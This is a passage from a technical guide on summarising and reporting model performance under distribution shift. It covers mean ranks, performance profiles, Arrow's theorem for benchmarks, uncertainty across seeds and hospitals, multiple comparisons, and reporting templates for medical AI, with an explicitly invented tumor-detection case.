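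The mean rank is attractive for a suite with mixed metrics because ranks don't depend on units. But ranks also discard the size of every difference. Noisy Student trails ERM by 0.1 on iWildCam and SwAV by 4.7 points on Camelyon17, and each gap lowers its rank by one place.

A performance profile keeps more of the information. It is a curve that gives, for every threshold t, the share of datasets with a gain of at least t:

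P(t) = (1/D) · (number of datasets with g_d ≥ t)

| Gain of at least | −5 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| SwAV | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The curves cross more than once. SwAV avoids losses of more than 5 points and sometimes gains a lot, while Noisy Student more often gains at least 2 points. If one curve were never below the other, the choice would be easy, but a profile can't settle the choice when they cross. With four datasets, each also moves in steps of 25%, so small differences between curves mean little. Profiles need gains in a common unit too, and they don't show which dataset produced which gain. (A common version measures how far each method is from the best one on each dataset. That curve can change whenever a better method appears, which measuring from ERM avoids.)

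### Why adding a method can change the order of the others

ERM, Noisy Student and SwAV all have a mean rank of 2.0. If we add DANN, which scored below ERM on all four datasets, SwAV's mean rank worsens to 2.25 because DANN beat it on iWildCam, while the other two stay at 2.0. Adding CORAL and FixMatch, which also scored below ERM on all four datasets, worsens SwAV's mean rank to 2.5. SwAV now looks worse than ERM, although no result for either has changed.

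When models are ordered by their mean rank, adding one model can change the order of the others. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found that this could happen in 44 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when they averaged each language model's ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2, the least accurate of the 16 models, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. The mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats, has the same problem because it always produces the same ranking as the mean rank.

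Voting systems have this problem too. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. They apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. When there are at least three models, no formula based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the overall order.
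- If every task ranks model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The formula works for any combination of rankings and gives a complete order without contradictions.

The mean rank violates the third condition. Majority voting, in which A beats B if it ranks higher on more tasks, satisfies the third condition but can violate the fourth. Gordienko and colleagues give an example that compares models on accuracy, speed and output length. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

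Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting can't produce a cycle if the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The rankings for all 57 subjects met this condition in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. With three methods, the condition means that at least one never comes last. ERM, Noisy Student and SwAV don't meet it, because SwAV is last on iWildCam, ERM on FMoW and Camelyon17, and Noisy Student on PovertyMap.

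### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, but averages of scores are unstable too. Zhang and Hardt measured this instability and compared it with how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree. For n tasks and m models, let R_i be the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ the average of these sums. Their measure of disagreement, which they call diversity, is

W = 1 − 12 Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (n²(m³ − m)).

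It is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

To measure instability, they looked for changes that alter the overall ranking without changing the order of the models on any task. For benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the differences between all models on that task by the same factor, much as leaving PovertyMap's correlation unmultiplied does. They searched for the combination of label noise across tasks that changed the ranking most. For benchmarks based on win rates, they ranked the top 20% of models and searched for weaker models whose addition would reorder them.

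More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could change order was 0.96 across benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those based on win rates. The search reversed 11% of pairs on GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, and 54% on OpenLLM, which has a diversity of 0.82.

These figures are worst cases, since the search could replace up to 99% of a task's labels. The plots also include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which lie at opposite extremes by design and may strengthen the correlation. But OpenLLM was unstable even when at least half of the labels in each task stayed the same. The search still reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model by 45% of the length of the ranking.

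The trade-off matters for distribution shifts because a suite that covers only similar shifts would give a stable ranking but teach us little. By the same formula, the diversity of the four shared WILDS datasets is 0.36 for ERM, CORAL, DANN, FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV. This is below the maximum of 1 mostly because the datasets tend to rank CORAL, DANN and FixMatch below the other three methods. For ERM, Noisy Student and SwAV alone, the diversity is 1, so there is no shared ranking of the three best methods for a formula to recover.

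### Measuring whether an average represents its parts

A score on one dataset is also an average, and we saw earlier that it can hide groups of examples on which better models do worse. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY of how well an average represents the parts of a benchmark. They first group questions on which a model makes similar predictions. Let w_i be the share of questions in group i, a_i the model's accuracy on that group, and μ its overall accuracy. For k groups, the measure is

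K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j

HARMONY = −(1/log k) Σ p_i log p_i.

K_i is close to 1 for a group whose accuracy is near the average and close to 0 for one whose accuracy is far from it. HARMONY is 1 when all groups have the same size and accuracy. It falls when one group dominates the benchmark or when some groups' accuracy is far from the average.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed questions that were too similar to others. On benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the reading test BoolQ, accuracy hardly changed. On those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA, it often changed significantly. However, they removed more questions from the benchmarks with low HARMONY, which may explain part of the difference.

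HARMONY can be high even when accuracy differs widely between groups. The scale b is 1.48 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 points, so it grows with the spread that HARMONY is meant to measure. For three equally large groups with accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, the median distance is 5 points, b is 7.4 points, and HARMONY is 0.98. For accuracies of 50%, 75% and 100%, the distances and b are both five times as large, so HARMONY is still 0.98, even though users in the first group get 50% accuracy instead of 70%.

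Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing HARMONY next to the average. They argue that a list of group scores doesn't by itself show whether the average is representative, and that such lists are hard to compare across benchmarks. Their recommendation is reasonable for a benchmark with many unnamed groups. But for six or eight known shifts, the list is short enough to read, and unlike HARMONY it shows which shift is the problem.

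### Three levels of uncertainty

None of these summaries shows how much the scores would change with a different sample of test examples, random seed or set of test domains.

**Test examples.** For n independent examples, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n). The Camelyon17 test set has 85,054 patches, so at ERM's accuracy of 82.0% the standard error would be 0.13 points if the patches were independent. But they come from ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. If a model's true accuracy varies between slides with a standard deviation of 6 points, for example, ten slides give a standard error of 6/√10 = 1.9 points, about 14 times as large.

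Miller and colleagues suggest that this similarity is one reason OOD accuracy varies so much between models on Camelyon17. When they imitated the effect with CIFAR-10 photographs, reducing the effective size of the test set increased the variation substantially more than reducing the effective size of the training set.

ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 has a standard deviation of 7.4 points across random seeds. Sagawa and colleagues followed the original WILDS in running 3 to 10 seeds depending on the dataset, but they don't say how many they ran for Camelyon17. In the original WILDS, Koh and colleagues used ten seeds for Camelyon17, and they ask for ten in leaderboard entries for it but only three for other datasets. The 7.4 therefore very probably comes from ten seeds, which would give ERM's mean a standard error of 7.4/√10 = 2.3 points.

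The standard error of a difference between two methods combines the standard errors of both. For SwAV, whose standard deviation is 2.0, it is √(7.4²/10 + 2.0²/10) = 2.4 points, so SwAV's lead of 9.4 points is 3.9 standard errors. Noisy Student's lead of 4.7 points is 2.0 standard errors. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.08 for Noisy Student's lead, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

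More seeds would make the means more precise but wouldn't help a hospital choose a good model. Koh and colleagues found that some models did well at both the source hospitals and the test hospital, but they couldn't reliably identify those models from the training and validation data.

**Domains.** A user at another hospital needs to know how accuracy varies between hospitals, and Camelyon17 has only one test hospital. Suppose a model's accuracy varies with standard deviation σ_H between hospitals, σ_S between slides at one hospital and σ_P between patches on one slide. For H hospitals with S slides each and P patches per slide, the variance of the average accuracy is

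σ_H²/H + σ_S²/(H·S) + σ_P²/(H·S·P).

More slides reduce the second and third terms but not the first. For example, if σ_H is 5 points, σ_S is 6 points, and there are enough patches to ignore the third term, the standard error with one hospital and 10 slides is 5.3 points. With one hospital and 1,000 slides, it is still 5.0. With five hospitals and 10 slides each (50 in total), it is 2.4.

One hospital is a sample of one, however many slides it supplies. Estimating σ_H takes at least two hospitals, and more seeds don't help because every model is tested on the same hospital. The differences between hospitals may be large. In the original WILDS experiment, ERM scored 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. WILDS also deliberately chose an unusual test hospital, so the result is a stress test rather than an estimate for an average hospital.

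The datasets vary a lot in how many test domains they have. Each split of PovertyMap has five test countries, while Amazon has 1,334 test reviewers. A mean over datasets gives these two equal weight, even though Amazon provides far better evidence about performance on new domains.

The choice of datasets also adds uncertainty to a mean over several shifts. SwAV's mean gain is 0.8 points higher than Noisy Student's on the four datasets they share. The standard error of this difference would be 1.8 points if those datasets were a random sample of shifts. They aren't, so the uncertainty about a new shift is probably larger.

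### Missing cells

Noisy Student has results on six WILDS datasets and SwAV on four, so averaging all available results would compare them on different tasks. Noisy Student's mean gain is −0.2 on its six datasets but +0.2 on the four it shares with SwAV. Using only shared datasets makes the comparison fair but discards results, and if many methods are compared, they may have no dataset in common.

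Another option is to estimate the missing scores. Zhang and Hardt did this using the scores of similar models to calculate diversity, and they warn that it may have made their estimates inaccurate. Estimating a score makes even less sense when a method can't run at all. For example, SwAV can't run on molecules because it has no suitable augmentations for them, and an estimated score would hide this limitation.

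For someone who would use ERM wherever a method doesn't apply, a missing cell can count as a gain of zero. The mean gain over all eight datasets is then +0.5 for SwAV and −0.2 for Noisy Student. This is a fair summary of that policy, but it favors methods that weren't run on datasets where they would have done worse than ERM.

It also helps to know why a cell is empty. WOODS, for example, marks the methods that could not handle forecasting without significant changes.

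### Multiple comparisons

The WILDS 2.0 experiment has 35 comparisons between an adaptation method and ERM. Suppose no method had any real effect and each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false gain would be 1 − 0.975³⁵, or 59%. They aren't quite independent, because all the methods on a dataset are compared with the same ERM result. If ERM happened to do badly on a dataset, every method would look better there.

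The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0014. SwAV's gain on Camelyon17 has a p-value of about 0.003, slightly above that threshold. On FMoW, Noisy Student leads by 3.2 standard errors if there were three seeds, but three seeds give such a rough estimate of the standard deviation that the p-value is about 0.06. The gains may still be real, since the correction is strict and the same two methods did better than ERM on both datasets, but more seeds would be needed to rule out chance.

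Picking the best of several methods also exaggerates that method's gain. If all six adaptation methods tested on Camelyon17 were exactly as good as ERM and varied as much between seeds, the best of them would still appear about 3 points better than ERM on average.

### The case for a single number

A single summary score helps a team choose among models when it can deploy only one. It also makes it practical to compare dozens of methods across papers. When researchers share that score as a target, it is harder to promote a method using only the dataset where it did best.

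A user who has to choose one method could give each shift a weight w_d, based on how often it will occur and how serious errors would be, then compare methods by Σ w_d g_d. On these scores, a pathology laboratory would choose SwAV and an organization that maps poverty would choose ERM. The unweighted mean suits only someone who expects all the shifts equally often and values a point on each equally.

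A comparison across papers doesn't have to rank every pair of methods. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that the choice of algorithm will always depend on the method used to combine rankings. A partial ranking puts one method above another only if it is at least as good on every dataset, and leaves other pairs unordered. On the four shared WILDS datasets, ERM and Noisy Student both rank above CORAL, DANN and FixMatch, and SwAV ranks above CORAL. ERM, Noisy Student and SwAV are unordered relative to each other. This ranking needs no common unit, and adding a method can't change the order of the others. But a tiny difference on one dataset can decide whether two methods are ordered. Noisy Student ranks above DANN partly because it leads by 0.2 on iWildCam, which is within the noise.

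Making the mean a common target can also encourage the wrong improvements. A method that gains 9 points on one dataset and loses 2 points on each of four others still raises the mean. Publishing every score, including the losses, discourages developers from advertising only their best results, without rewarding them for such a method.

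## Designing a test suite and a report for a deployed model

Public benchmarks rarely contain the shifts that a particular hospital or company will meet, so a team deploying a model usually has to build its own test suite. The suite also has a different purpose from a research benchmark. In their survey of OOD evaluation, Yu and colleagues argue that finding out where a model works and where it fails is more useful than giving it one overall score.

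### Choosing shifts and domains

The team should list the shifts it expects before it tests the model, because once it has seen the results, it may be tempted to leave out the shifts on which the model did badly.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) is a good starting point for this list. It proposes publishing a short document with every trained model, and sorts the factors that can affect performance into three categories: groups of people, instruments (such as the camera and its settings) and environments (such as the lighting). The sepsis models are a reason to add changes over time and changes in how people define or record the label.

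The list should also include cases where a likely shortcut fails. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube inserted as treatment. A model that relies on the tube would do well on these images but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. More X-rays with the same pattern wouldn't expose the problem, so the suite needs untreated patients as a separate test group.

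Each shift needs several target domains. In its draft recommendations for medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing at sites that supplied no development data. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

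Three sites may be enough to notice a serious problem at one of them, but they give a poor estimate of average accuracy. The 95% interval for mean accuracy extends about 2.5 times the between-hospital standard deviation to either side with three hospitals, and about 0.6 times with 12.

### Fixing the comparisons in advance

If there are enough target labels, the team should use the mixed-to-test comparison. The ID score then also shows how much target labels could improve accuracy. A better training method could exceed that score, although it is sometimes treated as a ceiling. If there are too few target labels, the team can use held-out source data instead, but the report should say so.

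The suite also needs an ERM baseline with the same network, starting weights, augmentation and tuning effort as the deployed model. On CivilComments, for example, Koh and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% for group DRO, 14 points above ERM. That lead falls to 3.4 points against the stronger ERM baseline from WILDS 2.0.

The report should state which unlabeled data and which pre-trained weights the developers used, and where both came from. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a hospital described as new had already supplied unlabeled slides. FDA likewise recommends that manufacturers name the dataset used to train any pre-trained model.

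Developers should choose settings using data from shifted domains that are not in the final test. Koh and colleagues recommend this especially for datasets like Camelyon17, where developers could easily overfit to the only test hospital. The FDA recommends that developers have no access to the test data and that they write the analysis plan before the study begins.

The plan also has to cover inputs that the system rejects. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease detectors that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photos as low quality. That detector may look more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. Suppose it rejects 20% of photos and gets 92% of the rest right, while the other rejects 5% and gets 88% of the rest right. If every rejected photo counts as an error, their accuracies fall to 73.6% and 83.6%, so the detector that rejects fewer photos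 scores higher. The FDA recommends checking this worst case and reporting the share of rejected inputs.

### A reporting template and a worked case

The following case is invented. A model detects tumor in patches of tissue slides. Its developers pre-trained it on unlabeled slides from 20 hospitals, then trained it on labeled slides from five of them. They chose its settings on three other hospitals and tested three shifts:

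- **New hospitals.** The test slides come from 12 hospitals that supplied no other data.
- **New scanners.** Technicians scanned one set of slides on four scanner models that were absent from training. The slides and their labels are the same for every scanner.
- **New guideline.** Pathologists now count smaller clusters of cells as tumor. They relabeled held-out slides from the five source hospitals, so the images are the same and only the labels differ.

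All scores are accuracies in percent, with each hospital or scanner weighted equally.

| | New hospitals | New scanners | New guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of target domains | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| ID score (mixed-to-test) | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| OOD score | 90 | 86 | 78 |
| 95% interval for the OOD score | 88 to 92 | 73 to 99 | 75 to 81 |
| Worst domain | 83 | 74 (scanner D) | 74 |
| Difference from ERM | +3.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
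| 95% interval for the difference | +1.7 to +4.3 | −1.9 to +3.9 | −2.2 to +0.2 |
| Likely component of the shift | Inputs (staining) | Inputs (scanner) | Relation of label to input |

Not tested: other organs, frozen tissue, children, and combinations of these shifts.

The intervals treat each hospital or scanner as one observation.

The model averages 84.7% over the three shifts, one point more than ERM. Based on that average alone, every hospital would get the same advice, but the results in the table support three different decisions.

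A hospital with a familiar scanner and the old guideline could reasonably try the model, which beats ERM at new hospitals. It should check some local slides first, because the interval of 88% to 92% is for the mean over hospitals, and accuracy at a single new hospital could plausibly range from 82% to 98%.

A hospital with scanner D should wait to use the model, which scored 74% on that scanner and between 89% and 91% on the other three. All four scanners were tested with the same slides, so the slides can't explain the difference. The mixed-to-test model scored 90% on scanner D, which suggests that the scanner's images are usable and that adding some to the training set would help. The developers should also test a second scanner of the same type, in case the first was faulty.

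A hospital that has adopted the new guideline needs a model trained on the new labels. That model would score about 12 points higher. More unlabeled slides wouldn't help, because they contain no information about the new definition of a tumor. The specialized training doesn't help here either, since the model trained that way did slightly worse than ERM.

### Existing guidance

Medical journals and regulators have their own reporting requirements. *TRIPOD+AI Statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updates a checklist for published studies of clinical prediction models. The EU AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

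| Source | Information to report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Results by group, instrument and environment, both singly and in combination, with confidence intervals where possible; relevant factors not tested | Voluntary proposal |
| TRIPOD+AI | Results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups; variation between sites, if studied; differences between development and test data | Guideline for published studies |
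| FDA | Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment, with confidence intervals; known gaps in the data | Draft, not binding |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy and the metrics used; foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy; performance for specific groups, where appropriate | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

In July 2026, FDA's website still marked its guidance as a draft and "not for implementation". FDA's agenda for device guidance puts the final version on the B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list.

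According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

All four sources go beyond a single average, but they leave many choices open. A study at one hospital can follow TRIPOD+AI without showing how accuracy varies between hospitals. The Act requires providers to declare accuracy but sets no general minimum number of test sites. None of the four requires an ERM baseline.

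The FDA recommends comparing a diagnostic device with a clinician, an existing device or the usual standard of care, using the same patients. This comparison matters more to a hospital than a comparison with ERM, because it shows whether the device would improve care. The ERM baseline mainly shows developers whether their special training method was worth the extra effort.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a card for a model that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. When the model detected a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups, a problem that results by age alone or gender alone would not show. The card also lists skin type, camera and lighting as relevant factors that the dataset didn't allow them to test, as the "not tested" line does in the template.

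System cards for language models sometimes break results down too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores by language on translated versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The questions are the same in every language, so a lower score in one can't be due to harder questions, though it could be due to a poor translation. The test covers only the shift in language, and people who speak different languages may also ask different things.

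Readers can easily miss a good breakdown of results if the summary leaves it out. FDA's draft includes an example report, with invented figures, for a model that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The report has tables of results for five hospitals and four recording devices, but the model card at the end gives only overall results. Overall, 55.3% of the patients that the model flags have the disease (interval 54.1% to 56.4%), and the lower limit meets the study's goal of at least 50%.

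At hospital B, however, the figure is 51.4%. The report leaves the interval for each hospital blank, but the patient counts imply about 49% to 54%, so hospital B would not meet the goal on its own. The goal applied only to the pooled results, and a difference this small could be partly due to chance. Still, a doctor at hospital B would want to know about it, and the card alone wouldn't show it.

### Practical objections

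A small developer may not be able to afford labeled data from 12 new hospitals. Some tests are much cheaper, such as the scanner and guideline tests in the invented case, which reuse existing slides. The developer can also take fewer slides from each hospital and spend the savings on covering more hospitals. If even that is too expensive, the shifts to test first are those that are common or could do the most harm, and the report can list the rest as untested.

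**Small groups.** In the FDA's example, about 75 of the 25,000 test patients (0.3%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and roughly 15 of them would have the disease. If the model found 13 of those 15, its sensitivity would be 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 96%.

Combining factors makes the groups even smaller. Five hospitals, four devices, six age groups and six racial categories give 720 combinations, with an average of 35 patients each. The FDA doesn't expect every subgroup to be large enough for a formal test unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. That seems reasonable, as long as the report gives the number of patients and the interval for each subgroup. Readers can then see from a wide interval that the model's performance in that subgroup is uncertain, which they couldn't see if it were merged into a larger group. Recruiting more patients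 from the subgroup would be better than either option.

**Privacy.** Detailed results require sensitive information such as race, and a table with very small groups can reveal facts about individuals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend consulting privacy and legal experts, and mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics. But the noise affects small groups most, and their estimates are already uncertain. A developer could instead publish results for broader groups and show the detailed table to regulators and hospitals in confidence.

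A company selling a model has a reason to test it on shifts that don't reduce its accuracy, unlike WILDS, which deliberately chose shifts that do. Listing the shifts in advance makes it harder to drop bad results, but the company could still list only easy ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and suggest outside audits as one further safeguard. Buyers can also ask for results on their own list of shifts.

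No list can include a shift that nobody foresaw, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can detect some of the changes that the test suite missed. The FDA suggests that manufacturers watch for changes in the patients, how common the disease is, the input data and how people use the device. It also suggests looking for faults such as missing values and duplicate records.

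Checks on the inputs are quick and take little effort because they need no labels, but an alarm doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. FDA notes that changes in the inputs don't always put patients at risk. A harmful change can also leave the inputs unchanged. In the invented case, a check on image colors might well detect scanner D, but it would miss the new guideline, which lowers the model's score by 12 points without changing the images.

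Measuring accuracy requires labels, but routine care produces them for only some patients. Suppose a hospital uses the Disease X model and sends only flagged patients for an echocardiogram, the heart scan that confirms the diagnosis. It can calculate how many flagged patients have the disease, but it doesn't see the cases the model missed. To find them, it would have to scan a random sample of the patients the model cleared. In the FDA's example, 4.6% of the cleared patients have the disease, so 100 extra scans would find about five missed cases.

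Detecting a decline takes time, even with complete labels. If sensitivity fell from 84% to 74%, a hospital would need about 95 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the change (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). At 20 such patients a month, reaching that number would take almost five months. Treatment can also change the outcomes that later serve as labels, as in the simulation of mortality and kidney-injury models.

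Some of this checking can happen before doctors rely on the model. In the FDA's example, each hospital first tries the model on some of its patients for a month, or tests it on historical records. After that, the system recalculates its performance every six months and sends an e-mail if the result is outside the expected range. By the arithmetic above, a one-month trial would reveal a broken data connection or a very large drop in accuracy, but probably not a drop of 10 points.

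Monitoring is most useful if the developer can act on the results. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers updates that a manufacturer plans in advance. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission each time.

An update can improve accuracy under one shift and reduce it under another, so the developer should rerun the whole suite for each new version. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, version 1 of a classifier for toxic comments performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the different groups much more evenly.
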